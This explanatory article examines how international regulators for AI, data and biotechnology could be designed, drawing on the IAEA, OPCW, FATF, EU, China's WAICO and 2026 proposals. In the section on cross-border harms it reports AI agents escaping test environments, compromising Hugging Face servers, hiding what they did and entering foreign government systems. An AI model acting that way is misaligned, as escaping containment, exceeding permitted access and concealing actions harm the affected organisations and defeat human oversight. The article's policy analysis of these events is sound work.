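# International regulators for AI, data and biotechnology: how they could be designed, and the risk of unaccountable expert rule

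## What a supranational regulator is, and which bodies exist now

An international regulator is a public body that makes, checks or enforces rules in more than one country. A well-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors measure nuclear material to check whether governments are diverting it to weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI), personal data and biotechnology cross borders easily, and people have proposed an international regulator for each. Supporters argue that national governments cannot contain the risks alone, because companies can move abroad and no government wants to hold back while its rivals press ahead. Opponents fear that unelected officials would settle political questions for the whole world.

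The idea of an international AI regulator became prominent in spring 2023, when three cofounders of OpenAI (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024) recount this history in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They thought the search for a single body had already faded within a year. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a patchwork of overlapping institutions with none in authority over the others, and so far they have been right about the patchwork. Whether something stronger should replace it depends on what powers "stronger" implies, since bodies called regulators can have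 very different amounts of power.

### International organisations and supranational authority

The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and four colleagues have tried to measure how much authority 76 international bodies held between 1950 and 2010. In *International Authority* (2017), the opening chapter of their book, they define an international organisation as a formal organisation for collective decision making that three or more states set up through a written contract and that has a permanent staff. This includes the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization, but not the trade agreement that preceded the latter, which had neither a standing assembly nor an executive. The definition also leaves out regular summits without a permanent secretariat, such as the G8, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose secretariat Hooghe and colleagues class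 as temporary.

A supranational body can make decisions that bind a state, or companies in it, without that state's consent to each decision. The classic example is the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six states created by a 1951 treaty that used the word "supranational". The High Authority could fine steel companies directly. An international organisation without this power has to act through its member states. It can ask a government to fine a steel company, but the government can refuse.

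*International Authority* treats states as bound by an international body even though they can leave, a point people often dispute. It defines authority as a recognised duty to obey, which holds for as long as the state remains a member. The chapter discusses the dispute over British membership of the European Union (EU). Opponents complained that the EU undermined Parliament's authority, and some defenders replied that Parliament stayed sovereign throughout. Hooghe and colleagues agree with the opponents about what authority means but draw a different conclusion about policy. Similarly, a right to withdraw from an AI regulator limits how long its authority lasts but does little to limit what it can decide in the meantime.

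### Delegation and pooling

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes two ways states can give up control. In delegation, member states conditionally grant authority to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court. In pooling, the states make decisions jointly, so a majority can outvote one of them. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) describes states as delegating authority *to* a body and pooling it *in* one.

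The Andean Community, a group of South American states, delegates a great deal of authority to its General Secretariat, which drafts legislation, prepares the whole annual budget and can take a member state to the Andean Court. But the members pool little authority, because they have kept their national vetoes over final decisions. By contrast, the member states of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopt regulations and conventions by simple majority, while its staff of about 300 mostly provides secretarial support. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on both delegation and pooling.

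A state that delegates authority risks having the staff pursue their own agenda, while a state that pools authority risks being outvoted. How likely it is to be outvoted depends on the voting rules. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists the main choices, including equal or weighted votes, and decisions by simple majority, larger majority or unanimity.

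A body's voting rule can be a misleading guide to its power, though. Hooghe and colleagues give a decision rule 0 points if each state decides for itself, 0.33 for unanimity or consensus, 0.66 for a supermajority and 1 for a simple majority. They then multiply this score by one weight for how binding the decisions are and another for whether states must ratify them. Suppose a body decides by simple majority, but its decisions are only conditionally binding (a weight of 0.75) and bind only the states that ratify them (0.5). Its score falls from 1 to 0.375, barely above the 0.33 of a body where every state has a veto but decisions bind outright. Judging how powerful a proposed regulator would be therefore requires knowing how binding its decisions are and whether states must ratify them, as well as how it votes.

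Across 72 organisations in 2010, Hooghe and Marks found almost no correlation between delegation and pooling (r = 0.02). Organisations with many members tended to have more of both. Those with a broad range of policies had more delegation and less pooling. Hooghe and Marks attribute this to domestic politics; the more policy areas an organisation covers, the more a government fears being outvoted on something its voters care about. The data cover only one year, so they are weak evidence about causes. But AI affects nearly every area of policy, and if the pattern holds, states would more readily give an AI agency a capable staff than give up their vetoes over it.

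Proposals sometimes call for a "co-governmental" regulator, which is not an established legal term. The closest established arrangement is a network of national regulators, in which officials from several countries' own agencies agree on common practice and apply it at home under their own laws. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, for example, central banks and bank supervisors agree on standards that have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them. Such a network may become influential, but it has no supranational authority.

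### A ladder of powers

A regulator's possible powers can be ranked from weakest to strongest. The weakest is to *advise*, for instance by publishing a report on what AI systems can do. Next, a regulator can *set standards*, such as a common method of testing those systems. It can *verify*, by sending someone to check that a state or company is keeping a promise, and *certify*, by formally judging that a company or a whole country meets a standard. It can *license* an activity, forbidding it to anyone without permission, and *punish*, for instance with a fine or a loss of membership rights. The strongest power is to *own and operate* the technology itself, as a jointly owned AI laboratory would.

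The four bodies that proposals for AI most often copy have different levels of authority. Among them, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the treaty that bans those weapons, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering.

| Body | Powers it has | Main limit | Who can overrule its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Advises, sets safety standards, verifies | Cannot license reactors or fine anyone; can report a state to the UN Security Council | A 35-state Board of Governors; on enforcement, the Security Council, where five states have a veto |
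| OPCW | Verifies through inspections; members can suspend a state's voting rights | No power to license or fine companies | An Executive Council of 41 states and the conference of all members |
| FATF | Sets standards, certifies countries by peer review, punishes by public listing | No founding treaty; relies on governments and banks to act on its lists | The plenary of its members, by consensus |
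| EU | All seven, each in some fields | Direct authority only within its member states | The EU's Court of Justice; governments and the European Parliament, by changing the law |

Only the EU has general powers to license and fine companies directly. The largest step on the ladder seems to be from certifying to licensing, since a licensing body decides in advance what others may do. The FATF makes that distinction less clear. It cannot forbid anything, but foreign banks may become wary of dealing with a country on its list. The ladder ranks formal power, so a body on a low rung can still have large effects if others attach consequences to its judgments.

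### How things stand in December 2026

No global body has binding authority over AI, data or biotechnology specifically, though some binding international rules affect them. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled on European delays in approving genetically modified crops, but it was applying trade law. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty on AI and human rights that states outside Europe may also join. It puts duties on the states that ratify it and leaves them to supervise companies. China has recently promoted two new organisations, one for data in Beijing and one for AI in Shanghai.

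The Shanghai body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, later listed 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. By 12 August, China's foreign minister put the total at 38. No member belongs to the G7 or the EU.

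*Интеллектуальное большинство* ("Intellectual Majority"), Anna Sytnik's article in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, gives the fullest account of the agreement's terms. WAICO has two permanent bodies, a Council of the member states and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. Each state has one vote in the Council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus, so on paper the members pool some authority. But WAICO covers only civilian uses of AI, its members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration, and published descriptions of the agreement mention no power to inspect, license or punish. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as training and technology sharing for developing countries, matching the supply of AI services with demand, and support for the UN. WAICO is therefore on the lowest two rungs, with a good deal of development aid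 as well.

Sytnik sits on an expert council for Russia's work in BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, and favours Russian involvement in WAICO, which makes her criticisms of its design more telling. WAICO may accept money from states, companies and private individuals if the Council approves, but the agreement does not cap one donor's share or require a public register of gifts. It also does not provide for a standing body of independent scientists, although WAICO aims to help coordinate technical standards. She points out that equal votes in the Council do not give members equal influence over how decisions are prepared.

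WAICO is also still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first of the 38 founders to approve it, and WAICO was then still preparing to become fully operational (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia's government had accepted the agreement by 18 November, according to the Russian news site Vesti.ru.

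*The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, a column in The Business Times, argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI even though it has no authority. That is plausible, since a country that trains its engineers on Chinese systems may well adopt Chinese standards too, but WAICO is too new for anyone to have tested it. The United States runs its own coalition, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains for AI and chips. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that members which also join WAICO could lose their place in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan belongs to both. *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, from UA.News, reports that China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO. Klein and Patrick warned in 2024 that a patchwork of institutions would let dissatisfied states set up rival ones, and this rivalry looks very much like a case of it.

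The UN's arrangements have near-universal membership but even less power. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025), the UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The 40-member panel convened in February 2026 and published its first findings shortly before the Dialogue opened. It made no policy recommendations, according to the technology news site The Stack. But it warned that without independent third-party testing, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill".

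The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with some 4,000 delegates from governments, companies, research and civil society. A second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to Daniel Johnson of UN News, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Stack saw signs that UN leaders would use that meeting to start considering a treaty, but noted that the UN has very limited power to enforce one. Neither the panel, which gives advice, nor the Dialogue, which is a forum for discussion, is an international organisation under Hooghe and colleagues' definition, because both are offshoots of the UN.

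Bodies at this level have little power to abuse. Most proposals for AI would go further, to verification, licensing or outright ownership, and they bring three dangers that critics tend to treat as one. Technocracy is the danger that experts, in answering technical questions, also decide matters of value, such as how much risk is worth accepting for a new medicine. Capture is the danger that outside interests, such as a large company or a powerful state, steer the body towards their own ends. Concentration of power is the danger that too much control gathers in one place, even if the officials are honest, competent and free of outside influence.

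## The argument for giving an international body control

Supporters of a stronger regulator seldom spell out their full argument, but most versions rest on the same four premises. First, the worst harms from advanced AI cross borders, so no government can protect its people alone. Second, competition puts any state or company that holds back alone at a disadvantage. Third, rivals who agree to hold back together will do so only if someone can check that they are complying. Fourth, a neutral body can carry out checks that rivals can't carry out on each other. If all four hold, there is a good case for an international inspectorate whose findings lead to penalties. The case for licensing or a jointly owned laboratory would need further premises.

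### Harms that cross borders

The incidents of 2026 support the first premise, though less strongly than one might expect, because the best known involved two American companies. More than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a New York company that makes tools for AI developers. The news agency dpa-AFX, in *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, called it the first time AI had escaped human control to commandeer resources and schemed to hide what it was doing.

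The incidents known to have reached another country did less damage. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a public statistics portal of Australia's health system without permission, but there is no sign that it reached personal information, according to Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026). An AI agent also tried and failed to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives, the broadcaster Global News reported in *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.

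The Center for AI Safety accepts in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that the damage so far appears limited, but it worries that the same abilities could do much more harm and that AI is improving faster than computer security. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the incidents mostly show bad engineering and says little follows from them about threats to human existence. Even if he is right, bad engineering in one country can still cause damage in another. But the premise also requires the harms to be large, and his objection bears on that. The scenarios that would settle the matter, such as an engineered pandemic, remain forecasts.

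Harm that crosses a border doesn't automatically call for an international body. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on regardless. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the American government could instead enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks, and threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. This seems a good answer for harms like those of 2026. It works less well for small countries, which have little power over an American or Chinese company, and for any harm so large that punishing someone afterwards would be pointless.

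### The cost of restraint

American politicians usually state the second premise as a race with China. Vice President JD Vance has said that if the United States paused for safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." António Guterres, who wants a common body, fears that the same competition could weaken safety. He warned in September 2026 of a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

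In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. Military uses of AI keep accumulating, and they think the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival or disable it for good. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so the leader's progress tends to help its competitors advance. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later.

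Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and unwritten know-how, whereas advances in AI, they say, spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. They also admit that an AI lead might last through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. They doubt that this would be enough, because returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would run short. However, six months after they wrote, the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That doesn't refute their point about diminishing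 returns, but the exception now matters more than it did in May.

The premise can hold even if the race has no finish line, because a state that holds back may still lose customers and some military advantage. Arbel and Tokson themselves think an American lead is worth having. If Washington and Beijing each expect the other to press on, restraint looks like a disadvantage to both. Arbel and Tokson suggest that talk of a race can bring one about, because each side reads the other's investment as a threat.

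Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, is more hopeful. He and colleagues reviewed 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 by the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in the passages on AI governance. This is weak evidence about how governments behave, since diplomats write such documents to be acceptable to all members.

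The evidence for companies is more direct, although it is second-hand. Infobae, citing the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es, reports that OpenAI staff warned managers about dangerous behaviour by its agents some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company continued the experiments to avoid delaying its commercial plans. But a single government can put the same rule on all the competitors in its own country, so an international body is necessary only when competing companies answer to different governments.

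### When promises between rivals hold

The third premise is easier to judge with a small calculation. Suppose a state has promised not to train AI models above a certain size. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains an amount g. If inspectors catch it, it gains nothing and loses an amount L. Let p be the chance that they catch it. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − p)g − pL, while keeping the promise is worth zero. The state has no reason to cheat when the first amount is zero or less, which works out as

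p ≥ g/(g + L).

If g = 10 and L = 30, the state complies when p is at least 10/40, or 0.25, so inspectors need to catch only one cheat in four. If the gain rises to 270 and the loss stays at 30, the threshold rises to 270/300, or 0.9, and inspectors must catch at least nine in ten. The threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so to bring it back down to 0.25, the other states would have to raise the penalty to 810, three times the gain.

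The size of g depends on whether the AI race has a finish line, which is disputed. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads are small and brief, g is modest and a fairly mediocre inspectorate would do. If instead the first state to build a very powerful AI gained a decisive lead, g would be enormous and p would have to be close to 1, so the regulator has to be most reliable in the situation where people most want one.

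A decisive lead also weakens the calculation's assumption that a state loses its gain when inspectors catch it, because a state that already had the powerful AI might keep it and accept the penalty. The expected value of cheating is then g − pL, and the state complies only if p is at least g/L. That threshold is a third with the first pair of numbers and 9 with the second. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, even certain detection would not deter cheating in the second case. Inspectors would therefore have to find the cheating early enough for other states to stop it, so their methods (the subject of "A treaty inspectorate for AI") matter at least as much as how often they succeed.

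The calculation assumes that a government cares only about average outcomes, and it ignores the rival. A government that suspects the other side of cheating will worry about falling behind if it keeps its own word, which in effect raises g. Inspectors therefore have to be good at finding violations and also convince both sides that they are. On the other hand, a state that values the agreement would lose it if its own cheating wrecked it, and that loss adds to L.

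Arbel and Tokson call building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "collective suicide with extra steps." A government that believed this would see no gain in cheating, so it should not need inspecting. Inspection matters most when a government thinks it could control what it built, and that confidence is part of the danger.

Nearly all the promises currently lack an enforceable outside check. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In the calculation, L is whatever embarrassment a company suffers when the public finds out that it broke a promise.

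### Whether anyone could be neutral

Rivals have sometimes checked each other without a neutral body. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's missiles by satellite, and under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites. So the fourth premise needs a reason why AI is different, and the best one is probably secrecy. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build a better one, but someone who examines an AI model closely may learn enough to copy it, and few governments would give a rival that chance. Third countries would also be more likely to believe a neutral body, because they have little reason to trust an American accusation against China or a Chinese one against the United States.

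The United States doubts that such a body would be neutral. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reports that many other speakers in the debate wanted formal measures to control military uses of AI. They included South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, who chaired the debate, and David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister.

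The American government's AI Action Plan, from earlier that year, gives some of the reasons. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* quotes the plan's complaint that too many international efforts favour burdensome rules, promote "cultural agendas" at odds with American values, or "have been influenced by Chinese companies". The complaint about Chinese influence is an objection to the fourth premise, since a checker under a rival's influence is no better than the rival. Trump went further in September 2026 and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

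Governments that want a common body have mostly replied by appealing to American and Chinese interests. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that guardrails would benefit both countries. He would prefer something like the IAEA inside the UN, but would leave that open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, would welcome action by the G7 or the G20, which he considers more focused than the UN. This is sensible diplomacy, but it answers a different objection, because moving the body out of the UN might please Washington without making Beijing trust its inspectors any more.

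The existing alternative to a neutral body is a good national one, and the UK's AI Security Institute may be the leading example. It tests new models with the cooperation of their makers. But the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving it early access to their models until October 2026, CNA reported. If even a close ally's testers need American permission, testers from a less friendly country would have little chance of getting access. An international body would do better only if a treaty gave it a right of access, and the United States would have to agree to that treaty.

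### What people asked for in 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They didn't specify the lines, and with a few weeks left, governments have agreed on none. The main requests since then have been less ambitious on enforcement and more specific about what an international body would do.

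On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Stubb and Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to test models before release and let qualified independent evaluators examine them, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI passes certain thresholds of capability. The signatories do not ask for a slowdown, define the thresholds or say what states should do once convened. On the ladder of powers, the proposed institution would have standard-setting and perhaps verification, although enabling verification could mean much less than carrying it out.

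The text has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Press reports gave the number of countries as 22, but two of the names are from Finland and one is that of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The United States, China, the UK, France and Italy did not sign at the launch. The absence of the United States and China matters because, as the two leading AI powers, they have the most to gain by cheating, and an agreement without them would mostly bind states with little to give up.

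The scientists' letter came out on 13 October with some 400 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. By 24 October, close to 500 people had signed. They accused the laboratories of irresponsible negligence and made three requests, which dpa-AFX quotes in full. They asked developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet at first. They wanted an international body to standardise safer ways to give such models outside access, and to "record and track containment failures". They also wanted developers to be required to report those failures to the body, for eventual publication.

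This body would be closer to an accident investigator than to a weapons inspectorate. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, compared it to aviation, where the whole industry learns from each crash. According to the news site Arab48, he added that cooperation on reporting need not mean a single regulatory system for every country. The letter therefore relies mainly on the first premise and hardly at all on the last two. An accident register is useful even to states that trust each other, and it is easier to agree on. But the signatories did not say who would compel a company to report a failure it would rather hide.

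Britain's proposal is the most recent. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public, for instance in science and medicine, and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

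Burnham relied on a letter from the institute, which thought AI could outpace people's ability to control it but was "highly uncertain" about this. It was more definite about present safety methods, saying there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

Burnham's proposal includes no new international body. Its advantage over the Finnish and Norwegian appeal is that it goes through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. But the G20's existing AI principles, from 2019, are not binding, and the Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The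 G20 has no permanent staff, so even if its members sign, someone will still have to decide who the independent experts are and which governments must let them in.

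## What the IAEA can and cannot make states do

For nearly seventy years the IAEA has had to settle who inspects a dangerous technology and which governments must let the inspectors in. No equivalent agency exists for biological weapons. Proposals for regulating AI often use the IAEA as a model, although Hatz (2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*) found that most studies of the comparison also stress its limits. The agency is good at measuring the nuclear material a state declares, but it is much weaker at finding what a state hides and has almost no power to make a state stop.

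### Who runs the agency

Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. Under the IAEA's Statute, the conference elects 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors and approves the appointment of the Director General. It can approve the budget or send it back to the Board with recommendations. The Board makes most other decisions, including whether a state has broken its promises, and usually needs only a simple majority.

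The other 13 seats on the Board go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Statute reserves ten for the leading members worldwide, then adds the leading member from any of eight regions that has none of the ten. The outgoing Board decides who qualifies. An elected member serves for two years and can't stand again for the next term, while the Board can designate the same advanced states every year. In practice the United States, Russia and China always have a seat, which might be a mild form of capture by powerful states. But none of them has a veto on the Board. When it voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, Russia and China opposed the resolution and lost by 23 votes to three.

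The Director General, currently the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, runs the staff for a four-year term under the Board's control. Staff may not take instructions from any government or reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. The staff report what they find, and governments decide whether it amounts to a violation.

The agency does this with a regular budget of several hundred million euros a year and a few hundred inspectors. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 38 inspectors in the field each day, or 11 days a year for each of some 1,300 sites. Unusual tasks need extra money, and partly depend on some governments choosing to provide it. The additional monitoring that Iran had accepted under a 2015 nuclear deal cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions,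 according to an IAEA (2025) report.

### From a declaration to an inspection

Joining the IAEA does not oblige a state to accept inspections. The Statute lets the agency apply safeguards at a state's request, "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". Most states accepted the obligation by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each of these states then concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency.

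The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, the UK and France) made no such promise. They offer some facilities for inspection and can withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

Under a comprehensive agreement, a state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. The original rule requires the design of a new facility about 180 days before the facility first receives nuclear material, when construction is nearly finished. A newer rule, called modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in February 2021. The IAEA insists that applying it is a legal obligation, but has since received no early design information on the new reactors that Iran has announced.

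Next comes accounting. For each period, inspectors compare what a plant should hold with what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Measurements are never exact, so a small gap is normal, and inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

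The agency judges how serious a loss of nuclear material would be against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and for plutonium it is 8 kg. The agency also sets a goal for how quickly it should detect the loss of that amount. For highly enriched uranium the goal is one month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

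Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA Director General's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*. At 60%, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is why press reports describe it as enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg themselves and estimated the rest from operating records, so while they had access they knew the stock to within a few kilograms.

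On routine inspections, inspectors mostly measure material, take samples and check seals and cameras. The state may send officials along, but they may not delay the inspectors. It may also reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the agency's most experienced ones.

All this covers only what a state has declared. The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that the agency introduced in 1997, gives it more information and access to more places. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* describes this "complementary access" as entry within 24 hours, sometimes with as little as two hours' notice. Inspectors used it 183 times in 2018. But a state can refuse to sign the protocol. At the end of 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had one in force, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

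| Group of states, 2025 | Number | What the agency could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation unfinished | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Little or no nuclear material, and an outdated exemption from most checks | 11 | Nothing |
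| Nuclear powers under the NPT | 5 | Material at selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |

For the remaining state, Iran, the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared nuclear material, as a Board resolution noted in June (IAEA 2026). So even in a good year, the agency could vouch for the absence of hidden nuclear work in fewer than half of the states that have promised to have none.

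Under a comprehensive agreement, the agency can ask for a special inspection of places outside the declared sites if it thinks a state's information is inadequate. It has done so against a government's wishes only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. Inspectors can't force their way in. The Board can treat a refusal as a violation, but governments then decide how to respond.

### From a finding to a penalty

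Under the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to comply and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can also suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. These penalties matter mainly to a state that wants the agency's help.

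Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. As ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* explains, this takes nine of 15 votes and no veto from the same five powers that the NPT exempts from compulsory safeguards. A state can also withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice, or quit the agency by writing to the American government, which keeps the Statute.

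Inspection and punishment can fail separately. A state has reason to keep its promise when p ≥ g/(g + L), where g is the gain from cheating undetected. The agency provides p, the chance of catching a cheat, and the Security Council is supposed to impose most of L, the loss from being caught.

### Programmes the inspectors missed

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections throughout the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with sweeping powers from the Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work was done at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the agency's inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Their accounts of the declared material had been broadly right, but those accounts did not cover the secret programme. The agency's main response was the Additional Protocol, which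 binds only states that accept it.

Syria's case took longer to settle. Israel bombed a building at Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007, and the United States then accused Syria of building a reactor there with North Korean help. Syria had not declared the site, and the agency had not found it. In 2011 the agency judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its Board declared Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. For more than a decade afterwards, Bashar al-Assad's government avoided any serious cooperation.

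Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, later promised Grossi full transparency. On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the agency about a store of natural uranium. Inspectors confirmed 73 tonnes of it, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, and on 29 August they examined the uncovered cooling system at Deir ez-Zor. Infobae's *El OIEA confirmó que el régimen Bashar al Assad construyó tres instalaciones* (2026) describes their report of 1 September, which identified three undeclared facilities: a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction, a plant for making its fuel, and a store for fuel and uranium waste. Grossi later said that the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

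The *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) called the outcome a victory for the safeguards system because it confirmed what the agency and the Board had concluded in 2011. The agency did read limited evidence correctly, but it missed the reactor while Syria was building it, and its finding had no practical effect for 15 years. Israeli bombs ended the programme, and a change of government let the inspectors in. Syria has still not brought an Additional Protocol into force, and some sample results are pending.

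### Violations that nobody reversed

Soon after North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the agency's Board reported the case to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

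With L so small, g/(g + L) is close to 1, and even excellent inspectors could hardly have deterred a government that wanted a bomb. The agency now monitors North Korea from a distance. In June 2025 Grossi spoke of "clear violations" there (UN News, 2025).

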